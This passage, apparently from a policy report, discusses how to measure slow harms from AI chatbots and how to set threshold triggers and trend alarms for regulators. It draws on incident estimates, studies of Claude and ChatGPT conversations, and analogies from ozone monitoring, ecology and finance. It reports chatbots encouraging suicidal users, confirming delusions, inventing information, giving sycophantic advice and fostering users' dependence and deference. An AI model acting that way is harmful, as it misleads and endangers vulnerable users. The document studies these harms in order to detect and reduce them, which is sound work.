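Mengesha and colleagues work through an example involving conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compare the number of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

Raw counts from public incident databases can mislead. A search of the OECD's monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. News databases also miss nearly all conversations of this kind unless someone is physically hurt.

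So they built a Tier 2 estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated how many people in the US use any chatbot in a given week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the US. This gave about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), this is the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
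3. They multiplied by the share of such conversations in which the chatbot responds badly. From figures that OpenAI published for its successive models, they put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations seeking support) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm (bad responses) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
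| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating". (The paper prints the last ratio upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but this doesn't affect the classification.)

Mengesha and colleagues gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning that the true figure probably lies between half and double the estimate, and gave exposure a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. Mitigating received 58.6% of the weight, escalating 9.8% and unclassifiable 31.6%. A draw counts as unclassifiable when either trend is within about 5% of flat. With these factors, only about 4% of draws should meet that condition, so the classifier presumably also applies another test.

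The estimate's inputs are less reliable than its arithmetic. OpenAI measured the 0.15% once, in October 2025, but the estimate applies it to every week of both years. The tripling of exposure therefore comes only from growth in the number of users. If people had also become more likely to confide in chatbots about suicide, the estimate would not show it.

The failure rates are even less certain. They closely match OpenAI's results on test conversations it chose because they were difficult, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimate of four million bad responses is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. Mengesha and colleagues reply that a stable bias cancels out when one year's figure is divided by another's. This is true, and it is the best argument for studying trends, but not every bias here is stable. Mengesha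 and colleagues assume that other companies' chatbots respond as ChatGPT does, and ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so any error in that assumption grew.

Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. The paper's inputs imply that chatbots gave about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The number probably peaked at around 150,000 a week in July 2025, just before the safer models arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. A regulator who compared only the yearly totals would have learned of the peak about six months after it passed.

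### When the rate falls and the harm grows

The obvious objection to the label "mitigating" is that estimated harm rose by 1.6 million conversations. When exposure triples, harm per exposure has to fall by two thirds to keep the total from rising, and here it fell by less than half. Mengesha and colleagues accept this, and write that the classification contains no information about the absolute scale of harm and that analysts should always read it alongside the underlying estimates.

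A tripwire therefore needs to track both the rate of harm and the total. An alarm on the rate alone would not have gone off at any point through 2025, and one on the total alone would eventually go off for any product that became popular enough, even if it prevented more harm than it caused. This is why Mengesha and colleagues also want analysts to subtract the harm that a product avoids. A high rate is a reason to change the product, while a high total with a low rate may be a reason to limit where people use it or to pay for more helplines.

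A falling rate of harm doesn't always mean anyone is safer. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant and one million of them come to harm. Then 200 million occasional users join, and almost none of them come to harm. The rate falls from 1% to about 0.33%, even though the original users come to harm as often as before.

The choice of denominator matters even more for slow harms, because heavy use can be part of the harm. For example, 1,000 people might each talk to an assistant five times a week, with ten of them dependent on it. If a year later 20 are dependent and everyone talks to it 15 times a week, the number of dependent people has doubled, but the number per conversation has fallen by a third. Dividing by users instead of conversations correctly shows a rise from 1% to 2%.

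Exposure to bad advice can grow faster than total use, and a monitor that tracks only the number of users would miss the difference. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, using OpenAI's data, that practical advice has become the most common type of request, at 28.1%.

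### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Developers can examine private conversations directly, while outsiders have to infer what happens in them from a few published percentages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used language models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They wanted to measure what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking the local economy above nature when she doesn't really see it that way. It could also draft a public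 comment for her that misstates her position.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values or what they did afterwards. So Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They rated three kinds, each on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or makes up information |
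| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

They also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

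A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it accepts "moderate" for a conversation that a person would call severe. The screening step also removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with anything moderate or severe in them.

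Severe potential was rare. Reality distortion was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential and around 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

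About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The average rate across all conversations would therefore fall if programmers simply used Claude more.

In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. Users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had taken an action they appeared to regret, such as sending a message Claude wrote. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to mention it.

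### Why single conversations cannot show accumulation

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, without tracking users across conversations. About 1,140 conversations in the sample (0.076%) had severe reality distortion potential. These could have come from 1,140 people who each had one, or from a few hundred who had one most days. Only the second pattern would suggest a harm that builds up, and it is impossible to tell from the data which occurred.

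The woman who keeps asking about her quarrel would be even harder to find, because each of her conversations might well score "none" or "mild".

Some researchers do follow people over time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on the logs of 19 chatbot users, with about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 accounts of harm from users and people close to them. Where the accounts gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, far longer than any one conversation. But both studies chose people for whom something had already gone wrong, so neither can show how common the pattern is. Measuring that would require following a random sample of consenting users for a year or more.

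### A rise without a known cause

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether disempowerment potential was increasing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which it keeps longer. They sampled over 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

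Because they applied the same classifiers to the whole series, a change in the grading cannot explain the rise. Several other things could:

- **Topics.** Riskier topics became more common. But the rates also rose within those topics, so this is not the whole explanation.
- **Models.** The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It unfolded over several months, though, and a new model alone would more likely cause a sudden jump.
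- **Openness.** Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.
- **Who gives ratings.** As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people leave a rating to complain about one.

The last of these can produce a rise even if nothing gets worse. Suppose 100 users leave ratings, five of them after worrying conversations and 40 because Claude made a factual or coding error. If better models eliminate 30 of those errors, five of the remaining 70 ratings come from worrying conversations, and the share rises from 5% to about 7%. Sharma and colleagues think several causes probably contributed to the rise they found. A developer could avoid the distortion from ratings by scoring a random sample of all conversations every month and keeping the scores after it deletes the text.

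A tripwire on this series would have fired in mid-2025. It isn't clear what the right response would have been, but the alert would at least have been a good reason to start collecting better data.

### Users liked the flagged conversations

For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Ratings were well below average where users had apparently acted or judged against their own values, but the classifiers often identified those cases by the user's regret, so low ratings are expected.

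The ratings are limited evidence because each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Some people may also have wanted to defer to the assistant and been right to do so. But a company that relied on satisfaction scores to detect this harm would probably miss it, and could mistake it for an improvement.

Companies also train models on human preferences, which could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. This suggests that such training would neither greatly increase the problem nor correct it.

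### OpenAI's figures and newer ones

OpenAI's prevalence figures from October 2025 cover three kinds of distress:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The first row, which Gomez and colleagues cite, therefore represents roughly 560,000 people and each of the others 1.2 million, with some overlap.

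OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion potential measure different things, although the numbers are close. OpenAI estimated the share of people whose messages showed symptoms over a week. Sharma and colleagues estimated the share of conversations with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, whatever that person's mental health.

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results significantly. For example, a detector might flag 90% of users with signs of psychosis and 0.1% of everyone else. If 700 of a million users show signs, it would flag 630 correctly and 999 wrongly. If an update raised the rate of wrong flags to 0.15%, the total number of flagged users would rise by almost a third, even though the same number showed signs of psychosis.

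OpenAI also says that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because it keeps refining its definitions and tools. That is sensible for a company trying to improve its detection, but it makes the figures unreliable for a trend alarm. Scoring the same conversations under the old and new definitions whenever they change would show how much of any rise comes from the new definition.

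Developers' newer figures mostly measure exposure or model behaviour. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so roughly one conversation in 550 combined a relationship question with a sycophantic answer. Anthropic then trained its next models on artificial conversations about relationships. In a test using difficult real conversations, the rate of sycophancy about relationships halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The researchers could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

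About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and similar problems, according to an internal OpenAI document. The New York Times reported this in November 2026, according to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may define advice quite differently, so their figures don't show that people confide in ChatGPT two and a half times as often as in Claude.

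### Helpful and disempowering delegation

Measuring how much people delegate to AI is easier than finding out whether delegating harms them. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, points out that many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment cannot distinguish harm from increased use. If everyone used AI to write all their code, the adoption figure would be 100% whether programmers had lost control of their software or were getting far more done.

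Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered when they can no longer see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered. Deferring to an expert can be fine too. This definition is reasonable for judging conversations but too narrow for some slow harms. A doctor who can't read scans without software may hold accurate beliefs and act on her values as long as the software works, but the hospital has lost its ability to manage without it.

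Existing measures are of limited help. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers, nearly all from before late 2023. About 57% of the measures assess the model, 43% its output, and only 25% how users interact with that output (some measures fall into more than one group). Seven principles, including freedom and autonomy, together account for about a tenth of the measures. The papers also give little guidance on what value of a measure should prompt a change to a system.

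The forum post suggests adding interviews to adoption figures, asking people whether they feel disempowered, and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. Its most practical suggestion is to test whether human overseers approve recommendations without checking them. Suppose officials at the public office accept 98% of a program's recommendations. They may be careless, or the program may be right 98% of the time. An inspector could slip in 100 recommendations that are clearly wrong. The officials are still making the decisions if they reject 90 of them, but not if they reject only five. Repeating the test every year would give a series of results on which to base an alarm.

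A reply to the post adds that planted errors mainly reveal the failures that testers expect. They also don't show whether an office would act on a real error once someone noticed it. Staff may keep quiet for fear of liability, or managers may respond too slowly.

### How the Antarctic ozone hole stayed hidden

The ozone hole is a famous case of a slow change that instruments recorded and people overlooked. The scientists' own accounts differ from the popular version and don't entirely agree with each other. In the popular version, NASA's satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but its software threw away the very low values over Antarctica as errors, and NASA discovered the hole in its own data only after British scientists published their findings in May 1985.

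British researchers had measured ozone from the ground since 1957–58. Spring levels began falling in the mid-1970s, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, but the decline took about ten years to detect. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers, explains part of the delay in the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*. Observers wrote up to a dozen readings a day on paper, and working out each ozone value by hand took about ten minutes, so a large backlog built up. When Shanklin compared one recent year with values from a decade earlier, he expected them to match, but they didn't. His boss thought it might be a one-off. The decline became unmistakable only after Shanklin had cleared the backlog and plotted every spring's minimum.

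*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, by the NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018), explains that NASA's software calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2017) gives the cut-off for flagging low values as 180 units. Processing ran about nine months late, so nobody at NASA saw the data for October 1983 until mid-1984.

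Bhartia and McPeters write that the team then noticed the flood of flagged values within hours and checked them against readings from a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station's readings were normal, about twice as high as the satellite's, but they were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. The next year's readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite, and in December 1984 the team submitted a summary of its results to a conference.

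Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. His letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone passed it on to the team that did. Shanklin still believes NASA missed the hole partly because it hadn't looked at the data its quality control was rejecting. Bhartia and McPeters have an obvious interest in denying this, but the conference summary predates the British paper by five months, which is strong evidence that they had noticed the hole. Schmidt concludes that poor communication between separate groups delayed the discovery more than blind trust in software did.

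The data rules still did some damage because their designers had based the range of plausible values on past measurements, which made a real change look just like a faulty instrument. The best signal was the number of flagged readings, which jumped in October 1983. A routine alarm on that number would have taken little effort. AI developers could set a similar alarm on the number of conversations that their classifiers screen out or cannot categorize.

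NASA had kept the flagged readings, so once its scientists believed them, they could extend the standard profiles to lower values, reprocess the old data and map the ozone hole. Sharma and colleagues could not go back to ordinary Claude conversations from 2024 because Anthropic no longer had them.

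## Threshold triggers: setting the level at which to act

A threshold trigger is easy to run, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the level at which it fires. A regulator can base this level on a known relation between dose and damage, the normal range of past data, or a judgement of how much harm is tolerable. The trigger has to fire some way before the harm becomes intolerable, because measuring and responding take time.

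### Critical loads: working back from the damage

European governments used the relation between dose and damage to tackle acid rain. Sulphur and nitrogen from power stations, traffic and farms drift across borders and come down on soils and lakes, which can neutralise only so much acid each year. An ecosystem's critical load is the most it can take without significant harm. The official definition in the German Environment Agency's mapping manual (2024) includes the words "according to present knowledge". A Nordic research programme agreed on the first definitions in 1986, and the countries in a convention on cross-border air pollution began a mapping programme in 1988.

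To calculate a critical load for acidity, scientists pick a chemical condition at which damage begins, such as a balance of aluminium and nutrients in the soil water that slows tree growth. They then estimate how much acid would bring the soil to that point, given how fast its minerals weather and neutralise acid. Nitrogen also over-fertilises habitats, so it needs a separate limit. For many habitats, scientists base that limit on observed effects on plants, and experts grade each value as reliable, quite reliable or expert judgement. They revised the values in 2011 and 2022.

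If a heath can take 10 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year and receives 16 kg, it exceeds its critical load by 6 kg. Researchers map such excesses across Europe and model which emission cuts would shrink them, and governments use the results to negotiate a ceiling for each country. *CCE Status Report 2026* (Geupel, Plha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method now supports the revision of the Gothenburg Protocol, the convention's agreement on acidification, over-fertilisation and ozone. Setting a critical load still takes some judgement, because experts give a range for each habitat. Geupel and colleagues compare a map based on the lowest value in each range with one based on the values that countries chose.

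According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, large cuts in sulphur dioxide have mostly dealt with acidification, but 73% of the EU's ecosystems still exceeded their critical loads for over-fertilisation in 2022. Scientists had worked out limits for both problems, so a well-founded limit was evidently not enough. Unlike a critical load, a tripwire also obliges someone to act.

For AI, the relation between dose and damage is mostly unknown. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures of AI ethics and found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those included a discussion of where the threshold should be. Loss of skill is probably the easiest harm to start with. The imaginary hospital could assign doctors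 different amounts of unaided practice, test them a year later, and see how much practice they need to stay competent.

### The normal range of past data

A regulator that doesn't know what level is harmful can still set a trigger at an unusual level. Suppose a helpline receives an average of 400 calls a month about chatbots, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20. If the monthly figures follow a bell curve and don't influence each other, an alarm at 440 calls would go off by chance about once every four years. An alarm at 460 would do so about once every 60 years but would miss smaller rises.

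This requires only past data, but the usual level isn't necessarily safe. If chatbots were already doing harm when the helpline began counting, the baseline includes that harm.

Updating the baseline can also hide a slow change. Suppose calls rise by 5% a year, and each year the helpline resets its alarm to 15% above the previous year's average. The alarm would go off only about once every four years, and staff would probably attribute it to chance, although calls would double in under 15 years. If the helpline had kept its original limit of 460, average calls would have passed it after three years. Keeping the old baseline alongside any new one is therefore important for cumulative harms.

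### Kruger National Park: deciding what is tolerable

Kruger National Park in South Africa manages its rivers, fires and vegetation with "thresholds of potential concern". *Taking stock after a decade* (Biggs, Ferreira and colleagues, 2011) describes these as upper and lower levels that warn managers before a change becomes unacceptable. When an indicator crosses one, managers investigate and then consider either acting or revising the threshold. The levels are based on anything from a fairly good understanding to what Biggs and colleagues call "intelligent early guesswork". People decide what is acceptable according to their values, within known physical limits.

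The park's limit on elephants rested on such a judgement. In 1967, officials capped the population at 7,000, or about one elephant per square mile, because several experienced people thought that more would do unacceptable damage to the vegetation. Annual culls kept the number near that level until 1994, when pressure from animal rights advocates led to a moratorium. *A framework for deriving and triggering thresholds for management intervention* (Scholes and Kruger, 2011) reports that nobody had ever properly researched or documented the origin of the rule.

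They also argue that it measured the wrong thing, because people were worried about elephants damaging trees, not about the elephants themselves. Large birds of prey nest in trees over about 12 metres tall, so ecologists could estimate how many breeding pairs a population needs to survive and convert that into a minimum number of tall trees. This still leaves room for judgement, but it gives people something to check.

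Scholes and Kruger report that when indicators crossed the park's thresholds, managers most often redefined the acceptable level instead of starting an expensive intervention. They take this as a sign that many of the levels were arbitrary. In the 1990s, for example, the park wanted lightning to start most fires, so it set a 25% limit on the share of burnt area that came from fires started by people. The share exceeded that limit in 1996. Managers raised the limit to 50%, then switched from a yearly figure to a ten-year average, and before the ten years were up it was clear that the average would exceed the limit too. In 2001 the park gave up the lightning policy.

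This was not a pure failure, because the repeated breaches showed that managers could not achieve their goal, and they eventually changed the policy. But the change took about five years, and an outsider watching the limit move from 25% to 50% could not have known whether the managers were learning or making excuses.

Other breaches led to more monitoring. In 2008, three of five sites on the Olifants River had 50% fewer kinds of small water animals than in the mid-1980s, a drop that crossed a threshold. The park's management committee asked for more intensive monitoring. The sites had recovered by June 2009, and the park closed the case.

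In 2011, Biggs and colleagues proposed defining a threshold more broadly, as any practical prompt for a decision, whether based on a social or a biological measure. They also said managers should state openly when a level is only a preference. This broader definition would suit slow AI harms, many of which have no natural limit.

### Why the trigger must sit below the intolerable level

Suppose harm becomes intolerable when an index of it reaches 100, and a response takes 18 months after the trigger to stop the index growing. If the trigger is also 100, the index will keep growing for 18 months past the intolerable level. The trigger must therefore be below 100, and how far below depends on how fast the index grows.

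If the index doubles every $d$ months, the intolerable level is $L$ and the total delay is $\tau$ months, the trigger $T$ is

$$T = L \times 2^{-\tau/d}$$

With a doubling time of 12 months, this is $100 \times 2^{-1.5}$, or about 35. If the index instead grows by a fixed amount $g$ each month, the trigger is

$$T = L - g\tau$$

At 2 a month, this is $100 - 36 = 64$. The table shows how the trigger changes with the delay.

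| Delay | Trigger if the index doubles every 12 months | Trigger if it grows by 2 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 59 | 82 |
| 18 months | 35 | 64 |
| 30 months | 18 | 40 |

A regulator that needs 30 months would have to act at a level of 18, which is less than a fifth of the intolerable level, when many people will doubt that there is a problem. A regulator that can act faster can wait for better evidence. Biggs and colleagues conclude that it is legitimate to set a threshold earlier just because an institution is slow. Setting the trigger at a fixed fraction of the limit, such as the 75% that EU groundwater rules use by default, is simpler but safe only if the harm grows slowly enough.

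A regulator that misjudges the type of growth can set the trigger at the wrong level. If it expects steady growth and sets the trigger at 64, but the index is doubling every year, the index will reach about 181 before the response takes effect. If it expects yearly doubling and sets the trigger at 35, but growth is steady, the response will take effect about 14 months earlier than necessary. When the growth pattern is uncertain, accepting the risk of acting early usually makes sense, unless the response is itself very harmful.

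The same arithmetic could explain the imaginary hospital's trigger of 12% missed tumours. The hospital has to act at 12% if a miss rate of 16% is intolerable, the rate rises by one percentage point a year, and finding the problem and training new teachers takes four years.

Scholes and Kruger do the calculation in dates instead of levels, and allow for uncertainty:

1. Choose an indicator, set a limit and add a safety margin. The size of the margin depends partly on how much risk people will accept.
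2. Project the indicator forward, and find the earliest date at which it has a reasonable chance of crossing the limit. By default, this means a 5% chance.
3. Subtract the time that the system takes to respond to an intervention, the time that managers take to organise one, and the interval between measurements.
4. Act if the resulting date has arrived. If it falls before the next measurement, treat this as an amber light, and measure more often or start shortening the delays.

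Scholes and Kruger illustrate this with elephants and tall trees, using a limit of one tall tree per square kilometre. They ran a simple model 100 times with different assumptions, and in 5% of the runs the number of trees fell below the limit by 2069. Because elephants mature slowly and trees take a long time to grow, an elephant contraception programme would have to start about 30 years ahead. Allowing three more years to organise it and one year between measurements gives 2069 − 34 = 2035 as the latest date for a decision. They stress that the example is theoretical, but it shows how a limit that seems two generations away can require a decision much sooner.

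It also shows that the exact limit can matter less than people expect. The loss of tall trees speeds up as they become rarer, so moving the limit hardly changes the date. The same is true of the harm index. If it doubles every year, raising the intolerable level from 100 to 120 delays the date it is reached by only about three months, far less than the year a committee might spend debating the number.

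### Tolerance-based monitoring for AI

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which responds to abnormal changes in a harm rather than to its presence alone. They describe three sequential steps.

Developers and regulators first agree on categories of harm. At present, OpenAI reports signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic's researchers report "disempowerment potential". These categories overlap, but nobody can add them together or compare them. Developers then measure the agreed categories continuously, instead of publishing occasional snapshots. The last step is to set the tolerances. A reportable event could be a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or a particular harm crossing a fixed level.

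Gomez and colleagues take their models from finance. Payment firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to set impact tolerances, the points at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. A bank might decide, for example, that its customers could cope without card payments for up to four hours.

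A regulator of AI harms would need both a baseline for identifying what is unusual, as in fraud detection, and an impact tolerance that sets the limit of what is acceptable, because an unusual rise may still be small and a normal level may already be too high. The trigger has to come before the tolerance is reached, early enough to leave time to act. If the bank needs three hours to switch to a backup system, it has to start within the first hour to stay within its tolerance.

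Finance had advantages that AI lacks. Fraud losses are measured in money, and both the bank and the customer have a reason to notice them. Under the Basel II banking rules, banks also had to agree on categories for their losses and report them consistently before tolerance monitoring could work. AI has no comparable agreed baseline, so each developer implicitly sets its own. Recorded incidents are too few to supply a shared one, and private developers hold most of the conversation data. Gomez and colleagues expect that a reliable baseline will require sustained data collection, probably from several companies.

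AI developers can have enough users to detect small changes in the rate of a harm. Suppose a developer checks a random million users each week and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI reported in 2025. That is 700 people, and chance alone would rarely move the count outside 620 to 780. The developer could therefore detect a rise to 0.08% (800 people) within a week or two. But a small change in its definition or detector could easily produce the same rise in the measured rate, so agreeing on categories has to come first.

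### When nobody knows a safe level

Many harms have no point at which they suddenly become serious. Scholes and Kruger accept that most limits in conservation are agreed points on a continuum. They prefer to use real tipping points where these exist, because there are fewer of them to monitor and less to argue about.

Slow AI harms may have more natural thresholds than it seems. The hospital's 12% miss rate is a debatable threshold, but if the hospital needs at least four doctors who can teach unaided scan-reading, falling to three is a real problem whatever anyone thinks about acceptable error rates. Thresholds based on the ability to reverse a harm may be easier to defend than thresholds based on the harm itself.

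Where no such point exists, Biggs and colleagues would still set a provisional level. They have seen uncertainty paralyse managers, and they recommend making a decision anyway, even a reasoned one not to act yet. Such a decision differs from waiting for more evidence because the managers have compared the likely consequences of waiting with those of acting.

A provisional level can also be too cautious. After culling stopped, Kruger's elephant population grew by about 6% a year, a rate that would take it to roughly two and a half times the old limit in 16 years. Biggs and colleagues report that the predicted damage had not occurred by then, though there was concern over the loss of large trees. This suggests at least some of the culling was unnecessary. But 16 years is not a long time to observe effects on trees, and the loss of large trees was what people feared most.

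### Staying just under the line

A single limit gives firms a reason to stay just below it. If a duty begins when 1% of an assistant's users are dependent on it, a company at 0.99% has no duty. California's SB 53 sets its limits at 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, so a great deal of harm can occur without reaching them.

Graduated levels reduce this problem. The company might have to report its figures at 0.5%, pay for an outside audit at 0.8% and change the product at 1%. It could still aim for 0.79%, but would gain less by doing so. Kruger adopted a similar system for its rivers in 2009 because its committee met only every two months, which was too slow to prevent low flows. As a river falls through a series of "worry levels", responsibility passes to the relevant level of management, whose staff can ask for water from upstream dams.

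It also helps to use several measures, as DORA does for banks' computer failures. A bank that keeps an outage under 24 hours may still have to report it because of the number of clients affected.

Neither approach helps if a company can get below the threshold by changing how it counts. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers usually know the most about emerging hazards and have the least incentive to report them, so someone outside the company needs to be able to check the figures.

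### Many firms, each below the limit

Suppose a regulator allows each AI companion app up to 100,000 dependent users. Five apps with 60,000 each would all comply, although together they could have 300,000. Lowering the limit for each app wouldn't solve this, because more apps could enter the market.

Critical loads avoid the problem by limiting the total that reaches an ecosystem, whoever emitted it. The limit for acidity covers sulphur and nitrogen together. According to guidance for the *Critical Load Function Tool* from the UK's Air Pollution Information System (APIS), different combinations of cuts to the two can bring a site into compliance. In some cases reducing either would be enough, and in others only one of the two cuts would work. APIS also helps users judge whether a single source's contribution is significant, given what the site already receives.

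For AI, a limit on the total would mean measuring people instead of products. A regulator could survey a random sample of the population each year and count how many are dependent on any chatbot. The count would include people who use three apps moderately and so look fine in each company's data.

The hard part is dividing responsibility once the total is too high. Without a prior agreement, every company could blame the others. European governments settled this for air pollution by negotiating a ceiling for each country. AI companies and regulators could agree on shares in advance, for example in proportion to hours of use, with smaller shares for products shown to cause less harm per user.

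### Moving the limit once it is reached

Others will probably do what Kruger's fire managers did and raise a limit after crossing it. By then, everyone knows how hard it will be to comply, and the original number nearly always has some weakness that they can point to. Their criticism may also be right, so a rule against ever changing a limit would lock in bad guesses.

A better solution is to fix the rules for changing it in advance. They could include:

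- a regular date for reviews, so that a breach does not decide when one happens
- the kind of evidence that would justify a change, such as a new study of how much practice doctors need
- a decision-maker who does not bear the cost of responding
- a requirement to respond to a breach under the old limit while a review is under way
- continued publication of the measure against the old limit for several years

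Critical loads come fairly close to this. Experts revise the values as new research comes in, while governments negotiate separately over who has to cut emissions. A country that dislikes its emissions ceiling can argue for a higher one, but it can't easily change the map of where pollution exceeds the critical loads.

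## Trend alarms: detecting a small, sustained change

A trend alarm responds to a sustained change in a measure, so it can fire before the measure reaches the limit that would set off a threshold trigger. It also doesn't require agreement on what level is intolerable, which is useful when nobody knows a safe level. But it needs a way to tell a small, lasting change from the ordinary variation in monthly figures.

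Looking for several rises in a row works badly, though it is the obvious way to detect a small, sustained change. In the first section, one of the imaginary hospital's alarms fired when the rate of missed tumours had risen for four quarters running, which takes five readings in increasing order. If nothing is changing, all 120 possible orders are equally likely, so the alarm has a 1 in 120 chance of firing in any quarter, or about once every 30 years. If the true rate climbs each quarter by a tenth of the typical random variation, the chance rises only to about 1 in 70, because one quarter that happens to be low breaks the run.

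### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories had a similar problem in the 1920s, when the American engineer Walter Shewhart invented the control chart. It separates routine variation, which any process produces, from variation with a specific cause. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed et al., 2001) recommends the chart for hospitals because the two kinds of variation call for different actions.

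The basic chart is a threshold trigger based on the normal range of past data. An alarm fires if a reading is more than three standard deviations from the average of a baseline period. Bourazas explains in lecture slides that the chart uses only the current reading, so it ignores useful information from the recent past.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps that information in a running total:

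$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The alarm fires when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. The symbols mean the following:

- $z_t$ is the reading in month $t$, measured in standard deviations above the baseline average.
- $k$ is the allowance, the amount of excess that the rule ignores each month.
- $S_t$ is the running total after month $t$, which starts at zero.
- $h$ is the level at which the alarm fires.

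The total can never fall below zero. Otherwise, several good years would push it far below zero, and a later harm would have to bring it all the way back up before the alarm could fire.

Suppose a measure drifts upward by 0.1 standard deviations a month, with no noise. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the total develops like this:

| Month | Reading | Added that month | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
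| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
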